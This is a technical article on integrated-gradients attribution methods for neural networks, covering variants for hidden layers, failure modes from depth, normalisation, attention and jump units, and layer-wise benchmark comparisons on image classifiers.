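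Conductance measures the flow from each input through each unit, so it can also show which units are responsible for one region of an IG map. Lundstrom and colleagues add up the flow through each unit from only a chosen patch of pixels. In a photograph with two traffic lights, they ranked the units of one layer by their contribution to the patch around the right-hand light and set the top 1% to zero. The attributions moved to the left-hand light, and the network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. When they instead removed the top 1% by ordinary conductance, the attributions scattered and confidence fell to 0.939. This is the result one would hope for, though it comes from a single image.

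### Averaging the slopes first

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, arrived at something close to conductance, apparently without knowing of it. Their method, EAP-IG, scores the connections between parts of a language model. Arora and colleagues call the underlying idea IG-inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes it for single components, which for one unit comes to

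IGinputsⱼ = (yⱼ − y′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂G/∂yⱼ at the activations for x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

IG-inputs interpolates between the token embeddings of two texts and takes gradients at the same network states as conductance. It averages these gradients over the whole path and multiplies the average by the total change in the hidden activations, whereas conductance multiplies each gradient by the change at that step and then sums the products.

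In the example, the slope with respect to y₁ is y₂, which is 0 for half of the path and then rises to 1, so it averages 1/4. The slope with respect to y₂ averages 3/4. IG-inputs therefore gives (1/4, 3/4), whereas conductance gave (0, 1). For each unit, the difference between the two methods is the covariance, along the path, between the slope and the rate at which the unit's activation changes. The difference is zero if either the slope or the rate is constant. Arora and colleagues accept IG-inputs as a reasonable approximation when the rate is roughly constant, but describe its path integral as misspecified.

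The attributions 1/4 and 3/4 sum to 1, the change in output, only by coincidence. The two slopes always add up to y₁ + y₂, which equals x, and x averages 1 between 0 and 2. If the top of the network is F = y₂² instead, the output still rises from 0 to 1, but the slope with respect to y₂ is 2y₂, which averages 1/2. IG-inputs then attributes 1/2 to y₂ and 0 to y₁, which accounts for only half of the change in output.

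IG-inputs saves little computation compared with conductance. It lets units in every layer share the same few runs of the network, but conductance could use the same runs if the program kept each step's activations until the next step. Hanna and colleagues use only five steps, so it matters which end of the path the sum includes. Their formula includes the input but not the baseline, which gives 0.36 and 0.84 in the example. The formula in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* includes the baseline but not the input, which gives 0.16 and 0.64.

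### Moving one unit at a time

The last variant holds the rest of the layer at its values for the real input and moves a single unit. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced it to estimate the effects of activation patching, and Arora and colleagues call it IG-activations. With all other units fixed, G is a function of yⱼ alone, and completeness gives that one variable the whole change in output:

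OneUnitⱼ = G(y) − G(y with yⱼ replaced by y′ⱼ)

The right-hand side is the drop in the score when activation patching replaces the unit's value with y′ⱼ. The exact one-unit version of IG therefore equals the patching effect, whatever the shape of G. Papers on patching usually subtract in the other order, which flips the sign. The same equality holds for a component that outputs a vector, if all its coordinates move together and we add up their attributions.

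In the example, y₁ moves from 0 to 1 while y₂ stays at 1, so y₁ gets an attribution of 1, and y₂ gets 1 by the same argument. These are the removal effects found earlier for x₁x₂, and they again sum to 2.

| Variant | Slopes taken at | y₁ | y₂ | Always complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer IG | the straight line between activation vectors | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes |
| Conductance | the activations for interpolated inputs | 0 | 1 | yes |
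| IG-inputs | the same, but averaged first | 1/4 | 3/4 | no |
| One unit | the input's activations, with one unit moving | 1 | 1 | no |

The "yes" entries assume a cut that nothing bypasses and, for layer IG, a baseline of H(x′).

If the one-unit version only reproduces patching, it is worth computing with ten gradients only when many units share each pass, because one altered forward pass gives the exact answer for a single unit. Marks and colleagues state that units can share passes as long as none of them feeds into another, so the extra computation grows with the number of steps and the depth of the network, but not with the number of units.

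If a program moves all the units of a layer in the same pass, it measures the slopes along their joint path. In the example, neither unit feeds into the other, but the slope for each depends on the other's value. Moving them together gives (1/2, 1/2), which is layer IG, not the patching effect. An efficient program for "IG-activations" may therefore compute layer IG, even when the formula beside it describes one unit.

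Attribution patching is a related method that takes less computation. It multiplies the change in a unit's activation by a single slope, taken at the real input. Here it gives (1, 1), which matches the patching effects exactly because F is linear in each unit separately. Like ordinary gradients, it fails when the score is flat at the input. It fails entirely when the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's normal output, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. That divergence is at its minimum of 0 for the unaltered input, so every slope there is 0. Hanna and colleagues note that IG-inputs still works with this score because the slopes at its blended inputs aren't zero.

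### What absence means for an activation

People know what a black pixel looks like and can argue about whether it means "nothing". But training sets the scale of each hidden unit, so a value of zero may be common for one unit and almost never occur in another.

A zero baseline is easiest to justify for units that follow a ReLU. Lundstrom and colleagues take a zero there to mean that the unit's feature is absent. This seems reasonable for a unit that is usually inactive, but less so for one that is nearly always active and carries information by dropping, for example, from 5 to 2. Values in a transformer's residual stream can be positive or negative, and zero has no special meaning for them.

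Sparse autoencoders partly avoid the problem of choosing a baseline for a hidden layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large collection. Training pushes each feature to stay at zero unless it is needed to rebuild the vector. For this reason, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) measures a feature's importance by the effect of setting it to zero. However, the features don't capture everything in the activation vector. In the autoencoders of Marks and colleagues, the rebuilt vector missed 1% to 15% of the variance, so they score the leftover error as an additional unit.

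A layer of all zeros may not make sense as a baseline, even if zero makes sense for each unit. Hanna and colleagues pass on a warning that zeroed activations can fall outside a model's normal range and break the model, even when the zeroed units are unimportant. Layer IG from a baseline of zeros also divides up F(x) − G(0), and G(0) may be a score that no input produces. Conductance and IG-inputs get their activations by running the network, so they can't start from a layer of zeros unless some input produces one.

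The main alternative to a baseline of zeros is the layer's activations on a counterfactual input, a text that differs from the original only in the respect under study. Marks and colleagues pair "The teacher" with "The teachers" and score the model's preference for "are" over "is". Suppose one unit responds to any noun and another only to plurals, and the score is the product of their activations. Both activations are 1 for the plural text. With a baseline of zeros, layer IG attributes 1/2 to each unit. With the singular text as the baseline, where the noun unit is at 1 and the plural unit is at 0, it attributes 0 to the noun unit and 1 to the plural unit.

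Neither answer is wrong. A counterfactual baseline is used to find what makes the model treat a plural differently from a singular, and by design it leaves out the computation that both texts share. Someone who wants to see that computation needs another baseline. Counterfactuals are also hard to find. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP-IG and related methods need a corrupted text aligned with the original, and ordinary prose may have no obvious counterpart. Arora and colleagues, like Marks and colleagues, use zeros as the baseline when they have only one text.

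As with pixels, the baseline should also match the test. A single unit's score from a zero baseline may not predict the effect of replacing its activation with the average over a dataset, which is how both groups check their results.

### Layer-wise IG and IG-Lens

Two proposals from June 2026 divide up other quantities. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) measures how much each token's incoming vector contributes to each token's outgoing vector within a single transformer layer, and how much of that contribution goes through attention and how much through the MLP. IG attributes a single number, so the paper uses the distance between the outgoing vector and its value at the baseline. Its method, Layer-wise IG, computes each incoming token's share in every attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel), then each head's share in the result of the MLP stage. Multiplying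 the two shares and adding over heads gives a token-to-token share.

Suzuki and colleagues checked these shares against IG applied to the whole layer, using BERT-base and 1,700 sentences. The best match, with an average distance of 0.214, came from a baseline that replaces every incoming token with a copy of the target token. Against a whole-layer reference with a baseline of zeros, the best distance was 0.769, though they warn that the two scales aren't comparable.

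The residual connection probably explains part of the good match. The assembled version holds that connection fixed, while whole-layer IG from a zero baseline includes the target token's attribution through it. When the baseline is a copy of the target token, the target's own vector doesn't change, so the assembled version misses no attribution through that connection. The shares measure only how far a layer's output moved, not whether the movement helped the model's final answer.

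*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) splits a predicted token's probability across layers. It takes the vector at one position after each chosen layer and feeds it directly into the model's final normalisation and output step, which turn it into a probability for the token. The path runs from a baseline vector through these vectors in layer order, and each layer's contribution is the integral over the segment that ends at its vector. The contributions sum exactly to the final probability minus the baseline's.

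Nguyen contrasts this with conductance, whose totals across layers don't add up to the change in the prediction. Conductance splits the whole change among the units of each layer, so adding up twelve complete layers would give twelve times the change.

The integral in IG-Lens is unnecessary, because each segment's integral equals the probability at its end minus the probability at its start. The default procedure computes this difference directly, without gradients. The logit lens, an older tool, gives the same probabilities layer by layer. Nguyen criticises those readings as biased, but IG-Lens consists of the differences between them, so the bias carries over. IG-Lens also leaves out whatever a layer contributes through the attention and MLP blocks above it, which Nguyen acknowledges as a trade-off for an exact sum.

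In an example with a small Llama model, IG-Lens attributed 0.59 of the probability of "anoi", the second half of "Hanoi", to the final layer. For the word "capital", it attributed 0.96 to layer 12, but this figure includes the contributions of all earlier layers because layer 12 was the earliest in the chosen set. Nguyen proposes testing the method by removing layers and checking whether the probability falls most for the layers IG-Lens credits most, but reports no results from this test.

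## How depth can degrade the attributions

IG can go wrong in a deep network for several reasons, only some of which involve depth. Some faults build up with every layer the gradient crosses, while others need just one layer of a particular kind, which may be the last one before the output. Scoring units in a late layer protects only against the faults that build up.

### Gradients that resemble noise

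In a deep ReLU network, the gradient can change abruptly between inputs that are almost the same, an effect called gradient shattering. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) isolated this effect in untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradients drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, they looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before it.

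They also proved how quickly the similarity disappears. The gradient at a unit is a sum over all routes from that unit to the output. A route contributes the product of its weights if every unit on it is active, meaning that its ReLU returns a positive number. When the weights are random, different routes are uncorrelated, so the gradients for two inputs are similar only to the extent that both inputs activate the same routes. The proof assumes that each input activates half of the units in every layer, and that a quarter are active for both. Each layer then halves the share of one input's routes that are also active for the other, and the correlation between the two gradients is

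1/2ᴸ

where L is the number of layers between the unit and the output. After five layers the correlation is about 0.03, and after 24 it is below one in ten million. L is network depth, so scoring units in a later layer reduces shattering.

With residual connections alone, the correlation decays more slowly, as (3/4)ᴸ, but still vanishes quickly. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit by its average and spread over a batch of examples, slows the decay further, to roughly 1/√L. For a 100-layer residual network with batch normalisation, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also multiplies each layer's contribution by 0.1. Experiments on small photographs, using convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers, showed the same contrast between designs with and without residual connections.

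The proof covers only networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training and leave open how it affects training. People apply IG to trained networks, where the role of shattering is a conjecture.

Averaging along a path should cancel noise that changes from point to point. Suppose that the noise in the gradients at two points on the path has an average correlation of ρ. Averaging over m points then leaves this fraction of the noise variance:

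ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

If the gradient noise is uncorrelated between steps (ρ = 0), averaging over 100 steps reduces its variance to 1% of the original. If the correlation is 0.25, at least 25% of the variance remains however many steps are used, so the noise keeps at least half its original standard deviation.

The points on a path from a black image are scaled copies of one picture, so they are much more alike than the pairs of inputs in the proof. The extreme case is a ReLU network without bias terms, the constants that layers add to their results. Multiplying its input by a positive number does not change which units are active, so the gradient is the same all along the path from zero and averaging removes no noise. Real networks have bias terms, but in the house finch photograph the surplus gradients still resembled one another along the path. Given enough steps, averaging would remove noise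 caused by shattering along the path more easily than noise shared by the whole path.

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, leave the line for this reason. They take gradients at many noisy copies z of the input, and average

(xᵢ − zᵢ) × [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point z]

The copies lie in many linear regions, each a set of inputs that activate the same units and so have the same gradient. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with the noise level tuned for each picture, this method gave smoother maps than IG and did better in a test that replaced the top-ranked regions with random values.

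With this method, every attribution in a linear model averages to zero because xᵢ − zᵢ is positive as often as it is negative.

Goh and colleagues suspect that shattering causes the noise in IG maps. But they tested DenseNet121 and ResNet152, which both have skip connections (residual connections are one kind), and Balduzzi and colleagues found that such connections greatly reduce shattering. Goh and colleagues' IG results also suggest that averaging over a few more straight-line paths does not help much. When they used five random-noise baselines instead of one, the maps became 6% to 7% smoother, but the scores on the replacement test barely changed (from 21.51 to 21.54 and from 21.05 to 20.99, where lower is better).

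### Hidden layers that stop changing early

In the brightness experiment on Inception, the hidden layers flattened early, as the output did. For thirty images, Sundararajan and colleagues measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between each layer's activations for a dimmed copy and its activations for the original. In the deepest block, which has 50,176 units, the distance was below 0.01 once α exceeded 0.6.

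A cosine distance of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, so the activations were still changing slightly. Cosine distance ignores vector length, but the Euclidean distance leveled off too.

This effect has been measured, and it concerns layer depth because it arises in the layers between the image and the scored units. It is not universal. In a network for screening molecules, the output was flat only between α = 0.9 and α = 1. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that gradients saturate only after a network has learned the relevant features well. If so, saturation results from training as much as from depth.

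The degradation depends on which variant of IG is applied to the hidden layer. Suppose that a unit's activation y rises steadily from 0 to 1 as α goes from 0 to 0.6, then stays at 1, and that the rest of the network computes y², so the output also rises from 0 to 1. Conductance gives the unit an attribution of 1, because it multiplies the output's gradient with respect to y by the change in y at each step, and that change is zero on the flat stretch. Layer IG also gives 1, because it moves y in a straight line from 0 to 1, so its path has no flat stretch.

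IG-inputs averages the slopes over the whole path before multiplying. The slope 2y averages 1 over the first 60% of the path and equals 2 over the rest, so the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. The unit's attribution is 1.4, although the output changed by only 1. The longer a layer stays flat, the more weight IG-inputs gives to the slopes at the real input relative to those earlier on the path.

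### Normalisation and the zero baseline

Transformers rescale their activation vectors many times on the way to the output. LayerNorm, a common way of doing this, subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries and divides by their spread:

LN(x)ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here σ² is the variance of the entries, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, a simpler variant, doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square. Rescaling the input barely changes the output of either one, since doubling every entry also nearly doubles the divisor.

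Now start at zero and scale a vector up to full size. As soon as the vector is large compared with √ε, the normalised result has almost reached its final value, and the rest of the path changes next to nothing. In one dimension, RMSNorm becomes

f(x) = x / √(x² + ε)

With ε = 0.00001, f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.999995 at x = 1, reaching 90% of that value by x = 0.0065. Ten evenly spaced steps sample the slope at x = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, where f is nearly flat. The slope, ε/(x² + ε)^(3/2), is about 0.01 at the first of these points and smaller at the rest, so the Riemann sum is about 0.0012 instead of about 1.

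The sum improves slowly with more steps. It is 0.11 with 100 steps, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.98 with 10,000. Sampling the left end of each step doesn't solve the problem, because the slope at zero is 316 and the sum with ten steps is then about 32.

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove this for LayerNorm without its learned scale and shift. If the baseline is zero and the number of steps is fixed, the total that IG assigns approaches zero as ε approaches zero. The reason is that all the steps lie at some distance from zero, where moving further along the path only rescales the vector, and LayerNorm cancels the rescaling. (The printed proof inverts a factor, which does not affect the limit.)

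The proposition is about the total. Individual attributions can still be large and cancel, as a vector with two entries shows. Let F be the second entry divided by the vector's length, F(x₁, x₂) = x₂/√(x₁² + x₂² + ε). For the input (1, 1), F is 0.71, and it is 0 at both of the baselines in this table:

| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0), ten steps | −1.04 | 1.04 | 0.00 |
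| Baseline (0, 0), exact integral | −2.05 | 2.76 | 0.71 |
| The same, with ε ten times smaller | −2.46 | 3.16 | 0.71 |
| Baseline (1, 0), ten steps | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gradient × input, divisor held constant | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Even when the integral is computed exactly, the attributions sum to the right total but depend on ε, a constant that programmers add for numerical stability and that has almost no effect on F at the real input. Most of the change in output happens where the vector is too small for the layer to normalise it properly, and ordinary inputs rarely produce such vectors. Taking more steps approximates the integral more accurately, but the attributions still depend on ε and on these unusual vectors.

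A different baseline solves the problem if the path stays away from zero. The path from (1, 0) to (1, 1) does, and ten steps along it give a total within 5% of the correct one. In the one-dimensional example, a baseline of −1 would not help, because the path to 1 still passes through zero. For a hidden layer, this is a reason to take the baseline from a second text, whose activations have a normal size.

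Mehri and colleagues use a different remedy, shown in the last row of the table. They treat the divisor as a constant when they backpropagate gradients, which makes the layer linear. The attributions then have the correct sum with a single gradient, but they omit any influence that works only by changing the vector's length. For example, x₁ gets no attribution, even though setting it to 0 would raise the output from 0.71 to 1.

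A single normalisation layer is enough to cause the problem in the proposition, so the problem does not depend on depth in either sense. At a transformer's last hidden layer, for example, network depth is close to its minimum, but layer IG from a baseline of zeros still has exactly this problem because of the normalisation layer before the logits. Convolutional networks with batch normalisation avoid it because, after training, batch normalisation uses fixed constants and amounts to a linear rescaling.

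The evidence from whole transformers is less direct. Mehri and colleagues measured how far 50-step IG attributions deviated from completeness on seven vision transformers, using 100 images and a baseline of zeros. The average error was 6.2 logits, with model averages from 4.0 to 8.5. They attribute this error to the instability in their proposition. But vision transformers add a position vector to each part of the image, so a baseline of zeros does not normally send a zero vector into the first LayerNorm. Repeating the test with many more steps would show how much of the error comes from approximating the integral with only 50.

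They also tested which of their corrections matters most in a method that sums gradient × activation and bias terms over all layers. On one model, restoring the normal gradient of LayerNorm lowered the score in a deletion test, where higher is better, from 71.7 to 49.9. Restoring the normal gradient of attention lowered it only to 65.2. Restoring both gave 61.2, better than restoring LayerNorm's alone, so the effects of the corrections are not additive.

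### Attention scores with no slope

A transformer's attention computes a score for each position by multiplying two vectors, a query from the position that receives information and a key from the position that supplies it. Softmax turns the scores a₁, a₂, … into weights s₁, s₂, … that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, which carry the information. If gⱼ is the effect on the model's score of one unit of weight at position j, the slope with respect to the attention score is

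∂F/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × (gⱼ − Σₖ sₖgₖ)

The term in brackets compares position j with the weighted average of all positions. In ordinary softmax saturation, one weight is close to 1. That position almost equals the average and all the other weights are close to 0, so every slope is close to 0.

*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) points out that the slopes can also vanish when several positions share the weight. In its example, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1, and the effect gⱼ is also 1 for both positions that carry weight, so all the slopes are 0. Removing one of these two positions' attention scores doesn't change the output, because softmax moves its weight to the other position, which has the same value. Only removing both changes the output. The paper calls this attention self-repair, by analogy with other cases in which later parts of a network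 compensate for a removed part.

Whether IG avoids this depends on how it moves the scores. Suppose the attention scores are 5, 5 and 0, which give nearly the same weights as in the example, and the baseline sets all three to 0. The output rises from 0.67 at the baseline to nearly 1. If IG moves all the scores together, the first two get about 0.165 each, because softmax is not saturated near the baseline. If it moves one score at a time, each gets only 0.003, which is exactly the effect of resetting that score alone. As with any pair of redundant features, this small value is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the score does not matter.

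Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a fact-checking dataset. They chose cases where several positions contributed substantially, then compared the effect of removing the two largest attention scores at once with the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The joint effect was usually larger. They estimated these effects from gradients instead of running the rest of the model, so that other parts could not compensate. The measurement therefore shows self-repair within attention but not how much it changes the final answer.

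To fix this, they recompute softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which spreads the weights more evenly, so positions with different values affect the gradient again. They also hold the divisor of each normalisation layer constant and halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations. The result is no longer the model's gradient. If all positions have the same value, the slope remains zero at any temperature.

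One attention layer is enough to cause the problem. Depth may make it worse, because a gradient that crosses many attention layers has more chances to lose signal, but Edin and colleagues' measurement does not test whether the losses accumulate. The loss affects only what passes through queries and keys. In the example, the slope with respect to each of the first two values is still 0.5, so a token can get full credit for the information it supplies and none for attracting attention.

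### Units that jump

Completeness relies on the fundamental theorem of calculus, which fails when the output jumps. Some sparse autoencoders use JumpReLU, a unit that returns its input if the input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 1, raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 2, but half of that rise is a jump at the threshold. The slope is 0 before the jump and 1 after it, so IG gives 2 × 1/2 = 1 instead of 2.

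The function ReLU(x − 1) has the same slopes as the previous function everywhere except at the threshold, and IG gives both an attribution of 1 at x = 2. This is correct for ReLU(x − 1), whose output there is 1. A method that uses only slopes can't distinguish the two functions, but setting the input back to 0 does, because it lowers the previous function's output by 2 and that of ReLU(x − 1) by 1.

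Taking more steps does not recover the missing amount. One can therefore tell a jump from a normalisation problem by doubling the number of steps several times and checking whether the gap between the total and F(x) − F(x′) shrinks.

In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere. That condition is too weak, because JumpReLU satisfies it even though its jump can break completeness. Completeness holds for the networks they had in mind, which are built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling and have no jumps.

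The failure follows from the definition and affects only gradients that cross the jump. Layer IG applied to the autoencoder's features, which are the outputs of the JumpReLU units, starts after the jump and so misses nothing. Conductance for the same features depends on the implementation. Multiplying each slope by the measured change in activation between steps includes the jump and gives the feature an attribution of 2, while using the derivative of the activation omits the jump and gives 1. Attributions to earlier layers or to the input miss every jump between there and the output. Depth therefore matters only because more layers may include more such units. Other hard switches, such as a router that sends each token to one of several subnetworks, have the same effect.

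### When the rest of the network is linear

None of these problems can arise if everything above the scored units is linear. Write the score as

G(y) = b + w₁y₁ + … + wₘyₘ

When the score is linear in a layer's activations, IG gives unit j the attribution wⱼ(yⱼ − y′ⱼ), and one step is enough to compute it. Multiplying the gradient at the input by the activation difference gives the same number. So does ablation, since replacing yⱼ with y′ⱼ lowers the score by wⱼyⱼ − wⱼy′ⱼ. A single gradient therefore gives the exact effect of removing any unit, and these effects add up to the total change in the score.

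IG and gradient × activation can agree even when the network is nonlinear. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the activation, so the two methods agree exactly when the baseline is zero. According to Sarpong and Commey, a basic version of LRP also reduces to gradient × input in such networks. Ablation can still differ from all three. For G = ReLU(y₁ − y₂) at (3, 1), the gradient methods give y₁ an attribution of 3, but setting y₁ to 0 lowers the output by only 2, from 2 to 0.

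Many image classifiers are exactly linear after their last convolutional layer. ResNet-50, for example, averages each channel of that layer over all positions and computes the logits from the averages. (A channel is the grid of activations that one filter produces.) Let Aₖₚ be the activation of channel k at position p, and Z the number of positions. A logit is then

F = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) × Σₚ Aₖₚ

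The slope with respect to Aₖₚ is wₖ/Z. With a zero baseline, IG gives that activation wₖAₖₚ/Z, and adding up the channels gives a score for each position:

IGₚ = (1/Z) × Σₖ wₖAₖₚ

Grad-CAM, a popular method for drawing heat maps on images, also produces one score per position. It averages the slopes of each channel over all positions, multiplies the channel's activations by that average, adds up the channels and replaces negative results with 0. Here all the slopes within a channel are equal, so their average is also wₖ/Z, and

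GradCAMₚ = max(0, (1/Z) × Σₖ wₖAₖₚ)

The two maps differ only in their negative values. Programs often rescale a map before displaying it, or sum the gradients instead of averaging them, which changes only the map's scale.

For example, suppose there are two channels with weights 2 and −1, and b = 0. The activations are 3 and 1 at the first position and 1 and 4 at the second. IG gives the positions (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5 and (2 − 4)/2 = −1, which sum to the logit of 1.5. Grad-CAM gives 2.5 and 0, so it omits the evidence against the class and doesn't satisfy completeness.

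The match between IG and Grad-CAM fails if F is a probability, because softmax is not linear. It also fails if the baseline is the layer's activations for a black image, which need not be zero, or if someone sums the absolute attributions over channels. In ResNet-50, a large gap between the two methods at the last convolutional layer must come from one of these choices or from the treatment of negative values, not from depth. In VGG-16, they can differ there even with a logit and a zero baseline, because further ReLU layers lie between that layer and the logits.

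## Layer-by-layer comparisons in image models

Researchers comparing attribution methods on an image classifier typically compute IG at the pixels and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. A difference in score can then come from the methods or from how much of the network each one had to explain. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele argued that this gives Grad-CAM a much easier task, so they ran every method at the same layers. They first tested VGG11 and ResNet18. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), they repeated the tests on the deeper VGG19 and ResNet152 and measured the scores layer by layer in seven convolutional networks. They used layer IG at hidden layers.

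### Four photographs in one picture

Their first test, the Grid Pointing Game (GridPG), joins four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid. The tester picks the class of one photograph, computes attributions for that class's logit, and checks how much of the credit lands on the right photograph:

L = (positive attributions inside the right photograph) / (all positive attributions)

A perfect map scores 1 and an evenly spread one scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and computed 2,000 attributions per method for each test.

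Using photographs that the model classifies with high confidence makes it less likely that one contains evidence for another's class, but doesn't rule it out. In one grid with two kinds of dog, the logit for the first dog responded to features of the second, so a faithful attribution map would score lower on that grid.

DiFull, their second test, closes this gap by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving it its own copy of the classifier, so pixels in the other three photographs cannot affect the score. Rao and colleagues also put the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. A method that highlights anything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it, will highlight both corners even though only one can affect the score.

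Grad-CAM averages a channel's slopes over all positions, so it can give credit to a photograph that doesn't affect the logit. Suppose each photograph in a two-by-two grid takes up one position, and a channel that responds to dogs has an activation of 3 in the top left and bottom right and 0 elsewhere. If the logit for the top left photograph equals the activation there, the slopes at the four positions are 1, 0, 0 and 0. IG with a zero baseline gives (3, 0, 0, 0) and scores 1, because all of the attribution falls on the top left photograph. Grad-CAM multiplies each activation by the average slope, 1/4, which gives (0.75, 0, 0, 0.75) and a score of 0.5.

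IG scored almost perfectly on DiFull at every layer. At the pixels, this follows from the dummy axiom, since the class score doesn't depend on the disconnected photographs. Rao and colleagues attribute the slight losses at hidden layers to stretching small maps to the size of the image. They also point out that passing DiFull is necessary but not sufficient, since random numbers confined to the right photograph would also score 1.

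LRP can still fail this test. Rao and colleagues add two units to the network: one sums the activations from the disconnected photographs, and the other computes the negative of that sum. They cancel in the next layer, so the network's output doesn't change. But a common LRP rule, z⁺, shares relevance only among positive contributions. If the real evidence contributes 1 and the new positive unit contributes 5, that unit gets 5/6 of the relevance and passes it on to photographs that have no influence on the output. This is the failure of implementation invariance described in the 2017 paper, and here it produces a visibly wrong answer. IG gives those photographs no attribution because the slopes through the two units also cancel.

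A third test, DiPart, keeps the separate classifiers but lets the convolutional layers take input from across the borders between photographs, as they would in an ordinary network. The scores were much like those for DiFull, except that IG's fell slightly towards the input, where more layers separate the pixels from the classifier, so each classifier is affected by pixels further over the border.

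### Scores rise towards the last layer

GridPG results were very different from DiFull results. At the pixels, IG's positive attributions were nearly as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. IG's score rose steadily towards the last convolutional layer in all seven networks, and at that layer IG, gradient × input and Grad-CAM all had similarly good scores. Grad-CAM scored poorly everywhere except near the end of the network. At VGG19's input, its median was below 0.25, the score for spreading attribution evenly.

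The usual comparison of IG at the pixels with Grad-CAM at the last layer therefore mostly measures the choice of layer. For ResNet152, however, the agreement at the last layer is weaker evidence than it looks because, as in ResNet-50, IG from a zero baseline and Grad-CAM can differ there only in their negative values, which don't affect the GridPG score. The VGG19 result is more informative because that network has nonlinear layers after that point.

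It is less clear what the rise means. Later layers have less network above them, which should make the gradients cleaner. But their maps are also coarser, and that matters because of how GridPG treats signs. Suppose the right photograph gets positive attributions that sum to 10 and negative ones that sum to −4, while each of the other three gets 10 and −10. In total the right photograph accounts for all of the score, but a test can grade these same attributions in quite different ways:

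| What the test counts | Share of the right photograph |
|---|---|
| Positive attributions only, as in GridPG | 0.25 |
| Absolute values | 0.19 |
| Net total of each photograph | 1 |

Pixel-level IG maps contain many large values that cancel, as Miglani and colleagues found on the flat part of the path. GridPG keeps only one value from each cancelling pair. A poor pixel-level score could therefore come from attributions that are right about each region as a whole but useless about single pixels.

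LRP, which Rao and colleagues added in the extended study, scored high on GridPG at all layers, including the input. They don't consider this a clear victory, because the result depends on a parameter γ that sets how much extra weight positive contributions get on the way back through the network. With γ at 0.01 or below, LRP localised poorly at the input, as IG did. With large γ it localised well, they think because the signs from the last layer then carry through to the input. The input map then highlights the same location as the last layer's map, where nearly every method does well, and leaves out the negative contributions in between, so a high score at the input can come from ignoring part of what the network computes.

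### Blurring the map

A simple blur improves IG's scores, as expected if cancelling values are the problem. Rao and colleagues replaced each attribution with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, using a Gaussian window K pixels wide with a standard deviation of K/4. Nearby positive and negative values then cancel before GridPG discards the negative ones. On VGG19 with K = 257, IG at the pixels scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer, although IG was explaining the whole network.

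They also checked whether the two methods succeed on the same grids, by correlating their GridPG scores across images. These are the rank correlations with Grad-CAM at the last layer, for maps computed at the pixels:

| Network | IG | IG, blurred (K = 129) | Gradient × input | Gradient × input, blurred (K = 129) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

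Blurring helped IG on both networks but barely helped gradient × input on ResNet152, which, unlike VGG19, has batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation was responsible by using a VGG19 that included it, and blurring did not systematically help gradient × input there either. They attribute this to batch normalisation centring the next layer's inputs around zero. The sign of a contribution then means little by itself, and the bias terms hold the information about whether it counts for or against the class.

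This would also explain why IG avoids the problem. Gradient × input leaves out the biases, so its local sums can be wrong even when all the noise has cancelled. For ReLU(x − 1) at x = 2, it gives 2, but the output is 1. IG from a baseline of 0 gives 1, because the bias determines where along the path the slope changes from 0 to 1. Completeness means that IG's attributions sum to the actual change in output, and blurring sums them locally. This explanation fits Rao and colleagues' results on both kinds of network, though they don't make the argument and the practical advice doesn't seem to depend on it.

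This gain has limited value because the 257-pixel window is wider than each photograph in the grid, which is 224 pixels wide. A map blurred to that scale can show which of the four photographs gets the credit, which is all GridPG checks, but little else. Blurring also pushes some credit across the borders, which slightly lowers the DiFull scores. Rao and colleagues describe the technique as free of hyperparameters, but K still has to be chosen. On VGG19, the correlation with Grad-CAM peaked at K = 129 and had dropped to 0.72 by K = 257.

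Blurring beat SmoothGrad when each was applied to IG on VGG11 and ResNet18, even with SmoothGrad set to the best of several noise levels. Blurring also needs no extra passes through the network, whereas SmoothGrad required computing IG for 15 noisy copies of each image.

### When every method gets its best layer

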